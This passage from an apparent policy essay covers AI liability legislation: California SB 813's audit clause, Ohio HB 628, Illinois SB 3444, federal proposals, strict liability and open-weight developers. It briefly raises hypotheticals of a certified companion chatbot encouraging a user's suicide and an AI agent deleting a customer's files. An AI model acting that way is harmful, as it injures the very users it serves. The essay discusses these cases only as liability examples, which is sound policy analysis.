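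The committee's analysis objected that a certified company would have little financial reason to look for new dangers or do more than the certificate required. Certifying bodies would compete for customers and might lower their standards to attract them. Only intentional misconduct could defeat the defence, so a business using a certified system would also have a reason not to examine it, so that nobody could prove it knew of a danger. The analysis gives the example of a certified companion chatbot that encourages a user's suicide, and says the victim's family could not have sued. Consumer lawyers added that courts could already consider whether a company had followed good standards, which seems to me the hardest objection to answer.

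The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified system had taken due care. Admissible evidence to the contrary could overcome the presumption, so the chatbot company's amended release plan might have been enough. The committee then approved the bill by ten votes to none, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

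By June 2026 the presumption was gone too, and the bill was mainly about standards for auditors. In July the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) proposed a clause on lawsuits that remained in the final law, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case about harm from AI. The law does not require companies to have an audit, and failing to meet one of the standards does not by itself make them liable. The state has until the start of 2028 to set up the system for designating expert auditors.

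The clause applies whenever someone has performed such an audit, whatever the auditor found. The chatbot company could use a favourable audit to argue that it had been careful, and the user could use an unfavourable one to argue that the company had ignored a warning. Audits therefore have roughly the legal status that industry custom already has.

### Bills in Ohio, Illinois and Congress

Ohio's House Bill 628, which had its first committee hearings in March 2026, is closer to the original SB 813. Under the bill, a court would presume a company was not liable if a licensed body had verified its system against the risk that caused the injury (Maisva, 2026, *H.B. 628 Bill Analysis*). This is the mirror image of Calabresi's rule, because the protection covers only the risk the company addressed.

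The presumption would be very hard to rebut. A claimant would need clear and convincing evidence, a much higher standard than 50%, that the company had committed one of a list of wrongs, such as hiding a known risk from the verifier, and that this had caused the injury. The chatbot user would probably lose even with a 64% probability of causation, her figure if the law had required approval before release.

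OpenAI backed a broader liability shield in Illinois, SB 3444. The bill would protect developers of the most advanced models when AI kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). To qualify, a developer would need a public safety plan and must not have caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. The bill has no means of enforcing the plan, so it would reward developers more for having one than for good practice. OpenAI said the approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed the bill, and experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass.

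Proposals in Congress mostly go the other way. Senate negotiators wanted a duty of care for AI companies, though their September draft would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). In October, Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). After winning both chambers in November's elections, Democrats were preparing bills on independent testing and company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

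### Strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that developers of advanced AI should be strictly liable for the harm their systems do because building them is abnormally dangerous, like blasting with explosives. Weil would also allow punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of one too large for any company to pay for. A narrower proposal, Illinois bill H.B. 5044, would treat chatbots as products and allow strict liability for the harm they cause, according to EPIC (2026).

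Strict liability removes much of the penalty for knowing about a risk, because a claimant no longer has to prove carelessness from the company's records. If every injured user in the earlier example could recover damages, skipping the evaluation would cost the company $6 million on average. Running it would cost $4 million, whether or not the company kept the results. Polinsky and Shavell find that disclosure rules make no difference under strict liability either, because customers who know they will be compensated do not need to worry about the risk.

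But claimants would still have to prove causation under strict liability. If only half of them could, skipping the evaluation would cost the company $3 million and running it would cost $3.5 million, so the company would skip it. The chatbot user would still have to prove that the replies led her to injure herself. In the Toyota cases, strict liability would not have settled whether the driver pressed the wrong pedal. Claimants would still have offered evidence of poor software development to make a software fault more believable.

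Companies would still have a reason to avoid keeping some records. A log that proves an AI agent deleted a customer's files is the customer's best evidence of causation, so a strictly liable company might prefer not to keep one. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, identifies two further distortions when a seller is strictly liable for harm that nobody could have known about at first. The seller may secretly test too much, to fix or withdraw a harmful product before the public notices, or test too little, for fear that a whistle-blower will leak a bad result. Strict liability therefore works better alongside a duty to keep records than as a substitute for one.

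### Small and open-weight developers

Rules about records cost small companies more in proportion to their size. An audit that a large developer could easily afford could use up a start-up's budget. A team of five may also make sensible decisions without writing them down. A safe harbour can make this worse if only large companies can afford to qualify. DFRLab's *Design Questions in the Software Liability Debate* (2024) lists ways lawmakers could limit liability, including by the size of the company and by whether it sells its software or releases it under an open-source licence.

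A company's size is a poor guide to how dangerous its system is, though, because a small company's chatbot can have millions of users. It would be better to base the duty on how many people use a system and how badly it could hurt them, which is how integrity levels work for other software. Public bodies could also publish standard tests that small companies could run cheaply, so those companies would have less excuse for not testing.

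Developers of open-weight models, whose numerical parameters anyone can download, usually cannot log how people use the models, and users can remove the safeguards. If another company altered a model before it hurt someone, the original developer's skipped evaluation is weaker evidence of what caused the harm, unless the evaluation would have tested how the model behaved after that kind of change.

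Evidence is in one respect much easier to obtain when a developer releases a model's weights, because a claimant's expert can download the original model and run the missing evaluation years later, without a court order and even if the developer has gone out of business. The developer therefore gains little by not looking for flaws, since others can find them.
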